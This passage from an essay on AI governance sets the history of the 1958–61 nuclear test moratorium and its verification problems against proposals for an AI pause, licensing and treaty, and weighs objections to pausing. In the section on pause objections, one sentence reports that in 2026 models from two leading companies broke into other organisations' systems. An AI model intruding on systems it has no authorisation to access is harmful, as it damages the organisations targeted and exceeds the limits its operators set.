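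That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva. They concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a treaty would begin. All three countries carried out more tests before that date.

Nobody built the monitoring posts, and *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how confidence in them collapsed. The Geneva scientists had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion. New American measurements suggested that the network could reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity might weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300.

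In 1959 the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look the same as five-kiloton explosions, but the true number was about zero.

More underground nuclear explosions would have improved these estimates. American researchers planned some but postponed them because the two sides could not agree on how to prevent anyone from using them to develop weapons. The moratorium thus delayed experiments that might have shown how to police a permanent ban, and the scientists at Asilomar would also face this difficulty.

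The other obstacle was inspection. For much of the negotiations, the United States wanted about 20 visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union, while the Soviets usually offered three. Burr and Montford quote Nikita Khrushchev, who later admitted that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. It set off more than 40 explosions in about two months, including one of 58 megatons, the largest ever. An American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium.

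American officials had not even let their weapons laboratories buy cable, in case the purchase looked like preparation for a test. The United States carried out a small underground test within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. The nuclear powers tested more weapons that year than in any other.

In his address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), President Kennedy resolved "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He rejected the idea of staying ready to resume testing, because leading scientists would not keep concentrating on an experiment that might never take place. His *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (January 1963) delayed some tests during negotiations but again ruled out an "indefinite moratorium".

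The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the American and Soviet governments more eager for a test ban, but they still could not agree on the number of inspections. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, where each country could detect violations with its own instruments. The treaty provided for no inspectors and left underground tests legal.

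Verification made a lasting ban possible, but only on tests that outsiders could detect. Fallout decreased greatly, although France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years. Other testing moved underground, where six countries carried out more than 1,500 tests over the next three decades.

By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963. Richards and Zavales estimate that the Geneva network would have done about ten times better than that. Even a more accurate forecast might not have produced a full ban, because American military chiefs wanted to keep testing.

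An AI treaty could divide the field in a similar way, because training a frontier model in a large data centre is fairly visible, like an atmospheric test, while research on better methods is easier to hide. If governments limited only large training runs, developers would have more reason to invest in that research. Finke therefore expects AI to keep improving under a cap on training compute, through better data and methods. Preparing in secret would also be easier than it was for the Soviet Union, since a small research team needs no test site.

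*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the lessons scholars have drawn from nuclear history, finds that a new technology can create brief periods when ambitious plans become politically possible, though most of the plans fail. When the partial test ban was agreed in 1963, a suitable text was ready because the Western powers had presented a draft a year earlier. This supports Scher and colleagues' decision to write a complete AI treaty before governments want one.

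### The arguments over an AI pause

Critics of a pause argue that progress would build up during the halt and cause a jump when it ended. The Soviet tests of 1961 are the clearest precedent, and Finke warns that AI developers who expected a halt to expire could prepare for that date. If training methods improved threefold a year during a two-year ban on large runs, the same chips could do nine times as much useful work when the ban ended.

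Supporters can answer that recombinant DNA research resumed without a dangerous surge because graded rules replaced the halt. Finke would similarly raise the limit on training compute in steps. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, which should make any surge smaller but requires much more surveillance. The objection is convincing against a halt that ends all at once and leaves preparation unchecked, but weaker against a gradual release.

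Another objection is that careful developers would stop while careless ones carried on. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so an American pause longer than that could give up the lead. Losing the lead would make the world less safe only if the leaders are more careful than their rivals. In 2026, models from two leading American companies broke into other organisations' systems, which weakens the leaders' claim to be careful but does not show that their rivals would do better.

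A pause would avoid much of the problem if it were shorter than the lead or if the main rivals joined it. It may not have to include everyone. France tested its first nuclear weapon in February 1960, and the testing moratorium lasted another 18 months, though the Soviet Union later gave the French tests as one of its reasons for resuming.

Advocates of licensing can also point out that somebody has to define a halt, enforce it and decide when it ends, and that these tasks are much of what a licensing authority does. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none named a condition that would end the whole agreement. The treaties mostly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave.

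For AI, he recommends a halt of fixed length and a new organisation, founded at the start, to set the conditions for safe development after the halt ended. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

A long pause probably needs such a body, though a short one can work without it, as in 1974. Supporters of a pause reply that it would give a new authority time to become competent, which is how a pause added to the value of licensing in the decision model. They are right if the authority is actually created, but American IVF research waited 13 years because the review board it needed did not exist.

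Maas lists many cases in which powerful technologies were given up, something that people who consider a halt impossible often assume never happens. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons known as "death dust". Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal.

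The list is less encouraging for AI than its length suggests. A country that gave up a ten-gigaton bomb could still keep thousands of smaller ones. Other projects, such as nuclear-powered aircraft, were expensive as well as risky. Maas acknowledges that political infighting or cost explains some of the decisions, and finds only a few cases in which concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure seems to have been decisive. These cases show that restraint is possible, but not how often it succeeds when a technology is already profitable.

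Many people who fear AI do not want to give it up permanently. Maas notes that some of the earliest writers to warn of extreme risks from AI also expected safe systems to help humanity survive other catastrophes. For them, a permanent ban would mean losing a major benefit.

### Missing cases

Judgments about how often halts work depend on which halts people remember. People easily forget technologies that nobody built, and Maas adds that even when historians find such a technology, they may assume it would never have worked.

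Failed halts can also go unrecorded, since a call by scientists for a pause may leave little trace if everyone ignores it. Nobody knows whether the record is missing more failures or more successes. Suppose that 20 halts were attempted and half of them worked. The success rate would look like 27 percent if historians knew of three successes and eight failures, and 73 percent if they knew of eight successes and three failures.

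The seven cases are also a narrow sample. Six come from biology, where researchers often depend on public grants and nearly always on physical material that an inspector can find. Most of the evidence is from the United States and Europe. Secret violations are hard to count. He Jiankui's experiment became public partly because he wanted credit for it, and a scientist who broke the same rule for other reasons might have kept quiet.
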